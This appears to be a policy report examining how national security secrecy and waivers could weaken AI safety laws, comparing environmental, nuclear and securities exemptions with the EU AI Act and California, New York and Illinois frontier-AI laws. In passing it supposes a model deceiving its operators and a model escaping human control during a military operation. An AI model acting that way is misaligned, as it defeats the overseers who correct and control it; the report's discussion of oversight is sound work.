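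In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly reported them to the US government. The companies said they had since restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They were also strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They said the findings did not affect the government's post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. The statement does not mention a pause.

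The case for keeping the method secret is strong. Adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages, hoping to read them later, and a published method would help them. Anyone who runs a vulnerable system can act on the warning without knowing how the attack works. The need for secrecy should also fade as organizations replace their old encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, although many other organizations will take longer.

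The companies are also withholding the exact dates of their discoveries. They may have a good reason, since rivals could use the dates to work out how fast the models are improving. But without the dates, nobody outside the companies and the government can check whether the companies reported the weaknesses as promptly as they say. An overseer with a security clearance could check this without publishing anything.

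A pause in research is harder to justify than secrecy. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, draws this distinction in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026). She welcomes coordination with national security agencies and considers responsible disclosure essential, particularly when defenders need time, but she opposes slowing the research itself. Cryptographers trust a system because it has survived years of attempts to break it, and she doubts that anyone can confine mathematical discoveries to one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the field as co-founder of a company that sells encryption products, but her argument does not depend on it.

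One of Reuters' sources made a similar point, saying that Anthropic had lost nearly two months to the pause and that, by some estimates, Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are right, a long pause could let a rival find the same weaknesses while American researchers weren't looking for others.

The fear of theft is the best answer to Goldwasser, because nobody can steal a discovery that a company hasn't made. It supports a short pause while companies improve their security, but it supports an indefinite pause much less.

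The NSA is considering longer-lasting rules. According to Geo News, the agency may require government clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, limit what commercial users can do, and ask to see significant code-breaking findings first. Some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own work. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to decide "who sees what when." Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, expected the effort to fail because foreign companies would do the research anyway.

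The joint statement mentions reports to the US government but none to a state. SB 53 would not necessarily have required a state report, since finding a mathematical weakness is not obviously a critical safety incident. But a model that can undermine internet encryption seems relevant to the summaries of internal risk that large developers send to California. The state could have received a warning that an unreleased model had dangerous cryptographic abilities, without details of the mathematics.

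### Models that nobody outside has seen

The models that found these weaknesses were unreleased, so outside researchers could not have tested them. The America First Policy Institute calls such systems "undisclosed models" and estimates that in early 2026 they were about two months ahead of the best public ones. Companies use a new model for their own research while they prepare it for customers. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and released it about four months later.

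A model used only inside a company is usually a trade secret rather than classified information, so no official has to approve the secrecy. Federal policy in June 2026 largely did not cover such models. The voluntary testing arrangement gives the government access for up to 30 days before a developer shares a model with trusted partners, although it also provides for discussions about models still in development. The export controls on Anthropic applied to two named models. According to reports the institute cites, a more advanced successor finished training that month under no controls.

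The institute suggests applying the voluntary arrangement to internal models, requiring companies to give agencies access to them, or having companies report regularly on what their best models can do. These reports would resemble the summaries SB 53 already requires. Under all three options, federal agencies such as the NSA would receive the information, and the institute would use the classified benchmarks to decide which models are covered. Federal officials would know more, but state regulators and the public might not.

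Federal officials may already see more than the June policies suggest. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes delays them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" but considers the government's handling of the encryption problem smart and proactive. Secret reviews may well stop dangerous releases, but without published decisions, outsiders cannot tell whether officials held a model back because it was dangerous or because its developer had annoyed them.

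When a model runs on a classified network, its developer may know less about how it performs than the government does. The military may hold the logs and change the model's instructions without telling the company. If the company has no cleared staff on the project, it might never learn that its model had failed. It would then have nothing to report under SB 53 and no reason to check its commercial version for the same problem.

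### Constitutional limits on classifying private research

Some people want the government to classify dangerous AI research even when a private company has paid for it. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine whether American courts would allow this. They regard the Atomic Energy Act as a reasonable precedent but argue that Congress would have to pass a new law giving an agency this authority.

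The First Amendment is the greatest obstacle to an order not to publish research. Such an order is a prior restraint, meaning that it stops speech before it happens, and courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. The government would have to show that publication posed a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat to public safety. Mark and Scher think academic research would have clear protection. Commercial research probably would too, although courts might protect it less strongly.

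Judges considered a similar question in the 1990s, when the government treated encryption software as a weapon and required a license to export it. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written and a paper explaining it. A federal judge in California ruled in 1996 that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is protected speech. An appeals panel also sided with Bernstein, but the full court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. Other courts may therefore find the case persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

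Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights, which nobody reads for their meaning. If they are right, the government could restrict the release of a model more easily than the publication of a paper on how to train one.

The cryptography findings would be a good test of these rules. Publishing a working method for breaking common encryption could cause immediate and irreparable harm, which the government could not claim about most AI research. But the NSA would have to explain why the companies and British officials had said there was no immediate threat. It could answer that only the method's secrecy kept the threat from being immediate.

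A court may never hear that argument, because people can give up much of their right to publish. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a secrecy agreement against a former CIA officer who had published a book without the agency's approval, even though the government did not claim the book contained classified information. If the NSA required AI researchers to hold clearances, they would have to sign secrecy agreements too. The government could then control much of what they published without a new law on private research.

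A voluntary pause is even harder to challenge. Officials may not coerce a company into silence, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), but they may ask for it, and a company that wants government contracts has good reason to agree. Cryptographers outside the companies are the most likely to sue, and they would first need to show that the government had ordered them to do something.

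## Security waivers of environmental, nuclear and financial rules

A security waiver removes a company's legal duty, whereas secrecy can leave the duty in place but prevent outsiders from checking compliance. Rules on federal agencies' use of AI already include waivers, but those in environmental, nuclear and financial laws have a much longer record. That record is the best evidence of how officials might use a security waiver in an AI safety law. Officials left two of the strongest waiver powers unused for decades, until the second Trump administration invoked both within a year.

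### Clean Air Act exemptions since 2025

Section 112(i)(4) of the Clean Air Act lets the president exempt plants that emit hazardous air pollutants from emission standards for up to two years if the technology to comply is unavailable and the exemption serves national security. Congress created the power in 1970 and reworded it in 1990, but no president used it until 2025.

Companies applied for exemptions by email. *Trump Exempted Some of the Nation’s Biggest Polluters From Air Quality Rules* (Olalde, 2026) draws on at least 3,000 pages of the correspondence. The EPA passed the requests to the White House and said its own air quality experts had played no meaningful role in deciding them.

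*How Trump Gave the Worst Polluters a Free Pass* (Lipton and Joselow, 2026) counts 202 exempt facilities in 39 states and Puerto Rico. The facilities include 71 coal-fired power plants, about 70 chemical plants, nearly half of the businesses that sterilize medical equipment, one of the country's two copper smelters, and all 11 coke plants, which make fuel for steelmaking.

Trump justified the exemptions in short proclamations with almost identical wording. In the first, *Regulatory Relief for Certain Stationary Sources To Promote American Energy* (Federal Register, 2025), he determined that the technology to meet new limits on mercury and other toxic metals did not exist "in a commercially viable form." He also argued that the limits might force coal plants to close, which could cause power shortages in a crisis. Until the exemption ends, the plants have to meet only the older, weaker limits.

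Mother Jones' *Trump's Toxic Pollution Exemptions Are a Gift to America's Dirtiest Coal Plants* (2026) cites an earlier EPA analysis that found only 27 of about 219 coal plants would need any technological upgrade. If that was right, at least 44 of the 71 exempt plants needed no new technology. There is still a reasonable argument for considering cost, since equipment that would bankrupt a plant is arguably not available to it, and military bases need electricity.

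The finding on coke plants is even harder to defend. In October 2025 the EPA concluded that the plants would not "face significant immediate compliance challenges" in meeting new standards, but six weeks later Trump determined that the necessary technology was not available. Just Security's *Challenging Toxic Air Exemptions*, by a lawyer for NRDC, an environmental group suing over the exemptions, adds that some of the waived duties were routine practices such as checking for leaks.

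Trump exempted about 20 more chemical plants in July 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Grants Further Regulatory Relief from Burdensome EPA Restrictions* (2026) said that the technology was not commercially viable "in many instances," which is a weaker claim than the law requires. ProPublica found many errors in the proclamations, including an exemption for a factory that does not appear to exist.

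The law also requires a report to Congress on each exemption. Trump sent the report on the coal exemption two days after signing the proclamation. The report, also titled *Regulatory Relief for Certain Stationary Sources to Promote American Energy* (White House, 2025), repeats the proclamation's reasoning and encloses a copy, but contains no evidence about any particular plant.

The exemptions gave the EPA time to weaken the rules. The coal exemption runs from July 2027 to July 2029, but the agency dropped the stricter coal limits more than a year before the exemption was due to begin. In a complaint about the coke plants, Earthjustice argues that the EPA used the exemption as a pretext to delay a rule while reconsidering it, which Congress had prohibited.

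Lipton and Joselow describe an accident at an exempt sterilizer near Richmond, Virginia. In April 2026 a faulty valve released 580 pounds of ethylene oxide, a carcinogenic gas, over nearby homes. The plant's permit allows 400 pounds per year. The waived rule might not have prevented the leak, because companies had until 2027 to install the monitors it required.

### The lawsuits over the air exemptions

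NRDC and its partners have brought five lawsuits in the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., and all five were pending in August 2026. The judge paused the coal case in September 2025. Mealey's *Federal Judge Upholds Abeyance Of Power Plant Exemption Suit* (2025) reports that the judge refused to lift the pause that November, in light of the EPA's plan to repeal the rule. The exemption therefore stayed in place while the agency pursued a repeal that would remove the reason for the lawsuit.

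In the chemical plant case, the U.S. government (2026) argues that the Clean Air Act bars this kind of review and that the court may not order relief against the president. If the court agrees, the requirement that technology be unavailable will have little practical value, because nobody could make the president withdraw an exemption that didn't meet it.

Courts have enforced limits on other energy and pollution decisions. In September 2026, a federal court ruled that the Energy Department had exceeded its authority by forcing a Michigan coal plant to stay open past its retirement date, according to PBS News' *Federal court rejects Trump administration order keeping Michigan coal plant open* (2026). Planetizen's *Trump does not have free reign to dismiss Clean Air Act violations* (2026) reports that a judge rejected the administration's attempt to end a suit in which the NAACP, a civil rights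 group, accuses the AI developer SpaceXAI of violating the Clean Air Act with its smokestacks. The Act lets private groups sue polluters, whereas only the government can enforce California's SB 53.

The U.S. Senate's *No Passes for Polluters Act of 2026* (2026), a bill introduced by two senators in April, would repeal the exemption in section 112(i)(4). For several other Clean Air Act exemptions, it would require the president to explain the facts publicly and win a two-thirds vote in each chamber of Congress, which would be very hard to do in a real emergency.

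### The Endangered Species Act and Gulf drilling

The Endangered Species Act bars federal agencies from approving projects likely to jeopardize the survival of a protected species. A committee of senior officials, nicknamed the "God Squad," can grant exemptions. Normally, at least five of its seven members must agree that a project has no reasonable alternative and that its benefits clearly outweigh those of options that would protect the species.

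Section 7(j) bypasses that process. The committee must grant an exemption if the defense secretary finds it "necessary for reasons of national security." Congress created the committee in 1978. It had met only three times before 2026 and had never used the security clause, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Endangered Species Act ‘God Squad’ Exempts Offshore Oil and Gas Operations*.

On March 13, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Interior Secretary Doug Burgum that oil and gas drilling in the Gulf of Mexico needed a security exemption. The committee met on March 31 and approved it unanimously. The meeting lasted 15 minutes, according to *Don't let Trump and Big Oil wipe out endangered species* (Wyner, 2026), a campaign group's page. *Trump Cabinet exempts Gulf drilling from species protections* (Stevenson and DiGiacomo-Rapp, 2026) calls the exemption the broadest in the law's history,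 covering all oil and gas activity in the Gulf's federal waters.

PBS News' *Trump's Endangered Species Committee exempts oil and gas drilling in the Gulf* reports that Hegseth pointed to Iran's efforts to block shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. A military that runs on oil has an interest in domestic supplies during a war. But Hegseth's formal finding focused on lawsuits by environmental groups. *When National Security Meets Endangered Species* (2026), from Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program (EELP), explains that he blamed the lawsuits for uncertainty that threatened military operations and readiness.

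That reasoning could justify waiving almost any law that people can enforce in court. If an AI safety law had a similar clause, a cabinet member could cite a lawsuit over a missing safety test as the official reason for waiving the tests. The developer would only have to persuade that one official that the lawsuit was delaying military work.

Rice's whales live only in the Gulf, and scientists estimate that fewer than 100 remain. Some protection may survive because the committee defined the exempt activities to include measures from existing wildlife reviews, according to Harvard EELP's *Endangered Species Committee Exempts Oil and Gas Activities in the Gulf*.

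*Court dismisses lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas analysis* (Farah, 2026) reports that in June a judge dismissed a challenge to a 2025 federal wildlife analysis because the exemption had made the dispute moot. NRDC's *First Amended Complaint for Vacatur and Declaratory Relief* (2026) challenges both Hegseth's finding and the committee's decision, so a court may have to decide how closely it can examine the finding.

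### Burned waste at Area 51

The Area 51 case shows what can happen when a president lifts only a duty to disclose. In 1994 former workers at the secret Air Force base in Nevada and the widows of two others sued the Defense Department and the EPA. They said the base had burned hazardous waste in open pits and that the fumes had made workers ill. They wanted to know what the smoke contained, partly so that doctors could treat the sick workers.

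Federal waste law required the EPA to inspect the base and make the results available to the public. The Air Force claimed the state secrets privilege and argued that even a list of chemicals could reveal what it was working on.

The EPA inspected the base during the lawsuits. In August 1995 the judge ruled that the agency had to release its findings unless the president exempted the site. President Clinton did so a month later. The waste law lets the president exempt a federal site after deciding that this is in the "paramount interest of the United States." Each exemption lasts for up to a year, and the president must report the reasons to Congress every January.

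Clinton exempted the base only from requirements to disclose classified information to unauthorized people. The base still had to handle its waste lawfully, and inspectors with clearances could visit. Clinton renewed the exemption every year, as did President George W. Bush.

The workers helped bring about an inspection but never saw its results. An appeals court ruled against them in 1998 because of the privilege. A doctor with a security clearance could have used the list of chemicals to treat them without making it public, but the exemption did not require the government to offer this option.

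### Companies' books and records

American public companies have had to keep accurate books and adequate accounting controls since 1977, when Congress responded to a scandal over companies that had disguised foreign bribes in their accounts. Under the same law, a company has no duty or liability under these accounting rules for national security work it does on the written instructions of a federal agency's head, if the head is acting under the president's authority.

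Each directive must state specific facts, and it expires after a year unless the agency head renews it in writing. The agency head must keep a complete file of directives and send the congressional intelligence committees a summary every October.

For example, an intelligence agency might direct a publicly traded AI developer to record the cost of a secret data center as ordinary office space. The exception covers only record-keeping and accounting controls. The company would still have to file financial reports, and defrauding investors would still be illegal. But auditors rely on accurate records to detect fraud, so the exception could make fraud easier to hide.

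In a May 2006 memorandum, Bush gave the director of national intelligence, John Negroponte, authority to issue these directives. *BusinessWeek* noticed the memorandum in the Federal Register while telephone companies were facing questions about helping the NSA. The magazine could not establish whether any company had received a directive, and none appears to have become public since. Investors therefore cannot tell whether companies use the exception routinely or have never used it. The intelligence committees should know, if the agencies have sent them the required summaries.

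### Reactors outside the civil regulator

Most American power reactors need a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent agency. But the Atomic Energy Act has long excluded certain reactors built for the Energy Department and reactors the Defense Department acquires for military purposes. Because the Act itself excludes these reactors, no official has to find that requiring a civil license would harm national security.

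On May 23, 2025, Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear power. Three of them expand the use of these exclusions or make them more valuable to companies:

- One tells the Army to have a reactor running at a domestic base by September 30, 2028. It also tells the Energy Department to approve privately funded reactors on its land to power AI data centers and other national security needs, with the first operating within 30 months.
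- Another created a pilot program for test reactors outside the national laboratories. It set a goal for three of them to reach criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by July 4, 2026.
- A third tells the NRC to create a faster route for designs that the energy or defense departments have already tested. The commission is not supposed to reexamine risks that those departments have addressed.

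Under the instruction to the NRC, a decision made for national security reasons could affect civilian reactors. If the Energy Department overlooked a fault in a test reactor, the commission might have less opportunity to find it before a company sold the design to an ordinary utility.

The orders authorized much more than companies had built by early 2026. In August 2025 the Energy Department chose 11 pilot projects from 10 companies. One of the companies, Aalo Atomics, began work in Idaho on a reactor meant to power an experimental data center. In November, Valar Atomics achieved criticality in an experiment with Los Alamos National Laboratory, using the laboratory's equipment and producing almost no power. The military flew one of Valar's reactors, unfueled, to Utah in February 2026. At that point, none of the pilot reactors was supplying an AI data center. A reactor could also meet the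 July goal without generating electricity.

A 1974 law may limit the Energy Department's authority over its pilot reactors. It requires an NRC license for the department's demonstration reactors if they supply a utility's grid or show that a design is suitable for commercial use. The administration describes the pilot reactors as research, but that description would be harder to defend if a company used one to sell electricity to an AI developer.

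Supporters can point out that the Energy Department has decades of experience with its own reactors and may be better prepared than the NRC to judge unusual designs. But the department is also trying to get these reactors built quickly. Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 largely because the agency both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety.

The department's review is also less open. The NRC's licensing process lets affected neighbors request a hearing, while the department can approve a reactor without one. The independent Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board advises on the department's defense sites but does not license reactors. In January 2026 NPR reported that the department had rewritten its safety rules for the new reactors and shared them with the companies before showing them to the public.

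### Which limits worked

| Power | Required finding | Who decides | Duration | Reporting | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act, section 112(i)(4) | Technology is unavailable; exemption is in the national security interest | President | Two years, renewable | Report to Congress on each exemption | Disputed in five lawsuits |
| Endangered Species Act, section 7(j) | Exemption is necessary for national security | Defense secretary; committee must agree | No end date in the clause | None specific to the clause | Scope unsettled |
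| Federal waste law (Area 51) | Exemption is in the country's paramount interest | President | One year, renewable | Annual report to Congress | Workers lost because of the state secrets privilege |
| Securities record-keeping | Written directive with specific facts | Agency head, under presidential authority | One year, renewable | Annual summary to intelligence committees | No known case |
| Reactors outside the NRC | None beyond Energy Department control or a military purpose | Energy or defense department | No end date | None specific to the exclusion | Possible, but no licensing hearing |

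The most effective limit was the narrow scope of the Area 51 exemption. Clinton lifted a duty to disclose but left the waste rules in force, so the EPA could still enforce them. The securities exception is also narrow, and it requires specific facts that the intelligence committees can check. But because its use is secret, nobody outside the government can tell whether those limits have worked.

End dates did much less to limit exemptions. Two presidents renewed the Area 51 exemption year after year, and the EPA dropped the coal limits before the coal exemption had begun. The Clean Air Act's reporting requirement became a formality because the president could meet it by sending Congress a copy of the decision. A report that had to identify the missing technology at each plant would have been much harder to write for a plant that already met the standard.

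The technology requirement had not stopped any of the 202 exemptions by October 2026, though it did expose weak claims. It should have been the strongest limit in the table, since engineers can check whether it is met. The Endangered Species Act has no comparable test, and Hegseth went from a request to an exemption for a whole industry in only 18 days.

For decades, the main restraint on both powers was that no administration chose to use them, so their record before 2025 made the two clauses look nearly harmless. If an AI safety law copied either clause, the exemption could go unused for years, and a later administration could still use it to exempt every frontier developer at once.

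## National security carve-outs in AI laws

A president or cabinet member has to sign most environmental waivers, but the main AI laws in Europe and the American states rely more on scope exclusions. A developer can therefore conclude for itself that a duty doesn't apply, and there may be no signed decision for anyone to challenge. Much depends on a few words, such as "exclusively" in the European law and "strictly conflicts" in California's.

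### Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates both AI systems and general-purpose AI models. A system is a product that people use, such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications. A general-purpose model is the underlying technology, which can power many systems.

The security exclusion is in Article 2(3), which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* reproduces in full. Under the first part of the exclusion, the Act does not "affect the competences of the Member States concerning national security", whatever type of body a state entrusts with the work. A government therefore keeps this protection when it gives a security task to a private company.

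The second part exempts AI systems from the Act "where and in so far" as someone, including a private company, sells or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes." A further sentence exempts systems that stay outside the EU if their output is used in the EU exclusively for those purposes. For example, an American company could use AI to analyze satellite images at home and send the results to the Polish army without coming under the Act.

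The EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Recital 24* explains how "exclusively" should work. Recitals help courts interpret an EU law but are not binding rules themselves. This one deals with three situations:

- If a company sells a system for both military and civilian purposes, the system falls under the Act and the company must comply. Police work counts as a civilian purpose here, so a face recognition system sold to both an army and a police force gets no exclusion.
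- If an army buys a civilian system, the army's military use of it falls outside the Act, whether or not anyone modifies the system. The seller still has to comply for its civilian customers.
- If someone uses a military system for a civilian purpose, even temporarily, the system comes under the Act. Whoever uses it that way must make sure it complies.

The last rule could be hard to comply with. Suppose that after a flood, an army lends a rescue service its software for finding people in drone footage. The rescue service would have to ensure that the software met the Act's requirements. But it did not build the software, and the manufacturer may never have written the necessary documentation, though a cautious one would write it anyway.

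Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) suggests that few companies will use the exclusion. It argues that a company selling to both security agencies and other customers would need compliant and non-compliant versions of its product, and that a product for security agencies alone might not be profitable. This argument is plausible for specialized tools but less persuasive for a frontier developer, which has already paid to train its model and can adapt it for a defense ministry at a small fraction of that cost.

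### The member states' reasons and their critics

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act excluded only AI for military purposes. The member states' governments also wanted to exclude defense and national security, which the European Parliament did not, and the governments won in the final negotiations. According to Verfassungsblog, the governments had tried to put almost the same wording into a privacy regulation in 2021, after the EU's highest court ruled that the security exception in EU law covers only purely governmental activity. The AI Act's phrase "regardless of the type of entity" contradicts that ruling, and the court may eventually have to decide whether this is allowed.

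Recital 24 gives the official reasons for the exemption. The EU treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state, and the recital calls international law a more appropriate framework for regulating lethal force. It also cites the "specific nature and operational needs" of security work.

The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), the European Disability Forum and the Center for Democracy and Technology have criticized the exclusion. Critics fear that governments will invoke national security to use intrusive AI in other areas, such as border management. The member states have no common definition of national security, and the concept is difficult to separate from public security, which the Act covers. Statewatch, a civil liberties group, has also objected to the Act's weaker rules for police and migration authorities.

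The governments have a good case for keeping EU regulators out of military operations, but a weaker one for exempting the companies that supply their militaries. International law restricts how an army uses force, but it does not require a developer to test whether its model can deceive its operators. Unless a member state passes its own law, nothing replaces the duties that the exclusion removes.

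Other EU laws still apply. For example, Verfassungsblog argues that EU data protection law applies when a security agency's AI system processes personal data that a private company originally collected. This helps the people whose data is processed, but it does little to reduce the risk that a model will malfunction.

### Whether the exclusion covers general-purpose models

The product exclusion in Article 2(3) refers only to "AI systems." Two other exclusions in the same article, for scientific research and for development before a product reaches the market, refer to both AI systems and AI models. This difference suggests that the drafters left models out of the product exclusion deliberately.

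The Act's duties for frontier developers mostly concern models. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. For the most capable models, they must also evaluate and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. If the exclusion covers only systems, a developer that sold a general-purpose model exclusively to armies would still have these duties.

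If the EU's AI Office demanded documents about a model that a defense ministry had commissioned, the ministry could invoke the first part of Article 2(3) and argue that the demand interfered with its national security powers. It could also argue that the model was just a component of an excluded system, and that excluding a weapon but regulating its main component makes little sense.

The ministry's argument is fairly strong for a model that a company trains solely for military use, but much weaker for one it also sells to the public. EU officials can examine the public model without learning anything about the ministry's operations, and the public needs the same protection whether or not the developer has a military customer.

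Some military work is exempt from the Act even without the security exclusion, because the Act generally does not apply to research, testing and development before a company puts a product on the market or into service. It can still apply to tests in real-world conditions.

### Security clauses in the three state laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026, the date anticipated in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The other two laws, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, take effect on January 1, 2027. New York's governor signed the amended RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. In Illinois, the duties to publish a safety framework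 and hire an auditor begin a year after the law takes effect.

| Clause | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redacting published documents for national security | Yes | Yes | Yes, including the audit report |
| Conflict with a federal contract | State law gives way | No clause | No clause |
| Following a federal standard instead | For incident reporting | For incident reporting, with copies to the state | For the whole act |
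| Sharing incident reports with other officials | State must "strongly consider" security risks | State may consider security risks | State must "strongly consider" security risks |

All three laws exclude risks from "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definitions of catastrophic risk. A developer therefore doesn't have to assess the danger of a lawful military operation that uses its model. If the model escaped human control during the operation, the state could argue that the risk came from the model rather than the government's activity. New York and Illinois also define a "person" as a company or other nongovernmental group, so a federal laboratory that trained its own frontier model would have no obligations under either law.

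The three laws use almost identical words for redactions. A developer may remove material if this is "necessary to protect" public safety, "the national security of the United States", or its own trade secrets or cybersecurity. It may also leave out anything that federal or state law forbids it to publish. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted original for five years.

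The developer first decides what to redact, but the clause does not make that decision final. An attorney general could argue in court that a redaction was unnecessary and that the published document therefore broke the law. Unnecessary redactions would be hard to detect, however, because the clause gives the state no right to see the unredacted document. The attorney general would probably have to demand it in an investigation.

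The redaction clause covers only documents that developers publish. Developers send incident reports and summaries of internal risks to the state in confidence, and none of the laws lets a developer redact these because it thinks national security requires it. The developer would need a different reason, such as a federal rule against disclosing classified information. This distinction is sensible because a state agency can keep confidential a document that would be dangerous to publish.

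Illinois treats audits differently. The auditor can see unredacted material, although the developer may require the auditor to read it on the company's premises and take no notes. The state gets only a redacted copy of the auditor's report, and DLA Piper (2026) notes that developers have discretion over the redactions. A private auditor paid by the developer may therefore know more than the attorney general who enforces the law. The legislature may not have intended this, because another section exempts "any unredacted version" of the report in the state's possession from public records requests.

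Only California's law, SB 53, has a clause on federal contracts. According to AGORA's copy, the act does not apply where it "strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract" between a developer and a federal agency. The act doesn't define a strict conflict, but the phrase probably means that the developer cannot obey both. For example, a contract that forbids a company to reveal that the Pentagon uses its model would conflict with a duty to publish a report on the Pentagon's version, but the company would still have to report safety incidents if the contract had no terms on them.

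This exemption is very easy to obtain. No official has to find that national security requires it, the contract can concern any subject, and nobody has to notify California. A developer could ask for a secrecy term that creates the conflict, and an agency would have little reason to refuse. The attorney general might learn of the term only when the developer raised it as a defense.

California may also have given up more authority than it had to, since *Hencely* lets states regulate federal contractors as they do other companies. In New York and Illinois, a developer with a Pentagon contract will have to show that federal law overrides the state's rule.

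**Federal standards.** Each state can let developers follow an equivalent federal law or guidance document. In California and New York, a designated federal standard can replace only the rules on incident reporting, and it must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's own. A developer that chooses the federal standard but fails to meet it violates state law. New York also requires the developer to send the state a copy of each federal report.

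Illinois goes further by letting compliance with the federal standard count as compliance with the whole act. To qualify, the federal standard must also require independent audits, which Illinois was the first state to mandate, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

A federal security waiver could affect state law through these clauses. Suppose Congress required developers to report AI incidents but let the president waive the duty for national security, and California accepted the federal law as equivalent. If the president then excused a developer from reporting, the developer could claim it had met every federal requirement that still applied and had therefore complied with California law too. New York's copying rule would not help, since there would be no federal report to copy.

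California and New York must withdraw their approval of a federal standard that is no longer equivalent to their own, but if the president waived the federal reporting duty, a developer might report nothing until they did. The states could avoid this problem by refusing to approve any federal law that allows such a waiver, since a reporting duty that the president can waive is arguably not equivalent to one without a waiver.

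### The Council of Europe convention and South Korea's law

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention does not cover national defense. Countries also do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, but those activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions.

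According to Verfassungsblog, the security exception is hard to justify because the European Convention on Human Rights, the Council of Europe's main treaty, has no such exception. The AI convention's explanatory report lists that treaty among the obligations that still bind governments. Someone harmed by a security agency's AI could therefore still bring a human rights case. But human rights law mostly gives people a remedy after the harm, and would not normally require a developer to report that its model had failed a safety test.

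South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, excludes AI that is both developed and used solely for national defense or national security. A presidential decree defines which systems qualify. The exclusion is narrower than the EU's because it depends on why the AI was developed as well as how it is used. If the Korean army used a commercial chatbot to plan an operation, the exclusion would not apply, because the developer made the chatbot for the public. The same use in Europe would fall outside the EU's AI Act under recital 24.

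The decree gives companies and courts a public definition to consult, which the EU lacks. But a president can widen a decree more easily than a legislature can amend a law.

### Pending bills in Congress

Congress has not passed a frontier AI safety law. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month.

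Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on September 18. According to Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, the bill would require developers to give the NSA full access to powerful models before release. The agency would test whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Mills does not mention a waiver.

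Senator Mark Warner's bill also relies on the NSA. According to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), developers would have to hand over a model's weights at least 21 days before introducing it into interstate or foreign commerce. A company that failed to comply would face fines of at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available.

Officials have little reason to waive either review on grounds of secrecy, because the NSA can already see classified material. The NSA's independence is a greater concern, because the agency also uses AI models in its own work and could end up examining a model that it had ordered and wanted quickly.

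A model could also be exempt without a waiver because of how the review's trigger is worded. If "release" means release to the public, a model supplied only to an intelligence agency might never need a review. Warner's reference to commerce seems broader, since selling a model to the government is commerce, but a developer that delivered its model under a secret research agreement might argue that it hadn't sold anything.

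Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in the US House in July 2026. The bill would create federal oversight of how companies develop and deploy frontier models. Its full title includes "independent evaluation" and "reporting," two of the things Illinois requires before it will accept a federal standard. If Congress passed the bill with a security waiver, the waiver could therefore weaken both the federal law and the Illinois one.

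A waiver could also come from another law, so reading only the AI bills won't show whether a president could suspend their rules. For example, the House bill to renew the Defense Production Act includes a power to waive regulations.

### One model for the public and a defense ministry

Suppose a large developer in San Francisco trains a frontier model and sells a chatbot that runs on it to the public in California and the EU. The developer also retrains a copy of the model to plan supply routes and suggest targets for the German defense ministry, and provides that version only to the ministry.

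The developer must meet all of the EU AI Act's duties for AI models with respect to the shared base model, because the chatbot puts that model on the European market. The chatbot must also meet the rules for AI systems, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine. If a German officer used the chatbot to draft battle orders, that use would fall outside the Act, but the developer's duties to the public would not change.

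The ministry's version falls outside the rules for AI systems as long as the ministry uses it only for defense. If the ministry shared it with the federal police to investigate ordinary crime, the rules would apply to that use. It is less certain whether the rules for AI models still apply to the retrained model. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a developer's later changes to a model as part of that model's life cycle, so the AI Office could ask the developer to include them in its risk assessment. Germany would probably object that such a request affected its national security powers.

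California's law gives the German project much less protection. SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, except to develop or evaluate it. The German ministry is a third party, so if the retraining was substantial, the developer must publish a transparency report on the ministry's version, including its intended uses and release date. The clauses on federal contracts and federal activity do not cover the project, because both refer to the US government.

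SB 53 would let the developer redact the report to protect trade secrets or public safety. It also allows redactions to protect national security or comply with the law, but only "the national security of the United States" and federal or state law. To withhold an ally's military plans on national security grounds, the developer would have to argue that exposing them would also harm American security, which is plausible. If German law forbade the developer to tell California about a safety incident, SB 53 would offer no exception.

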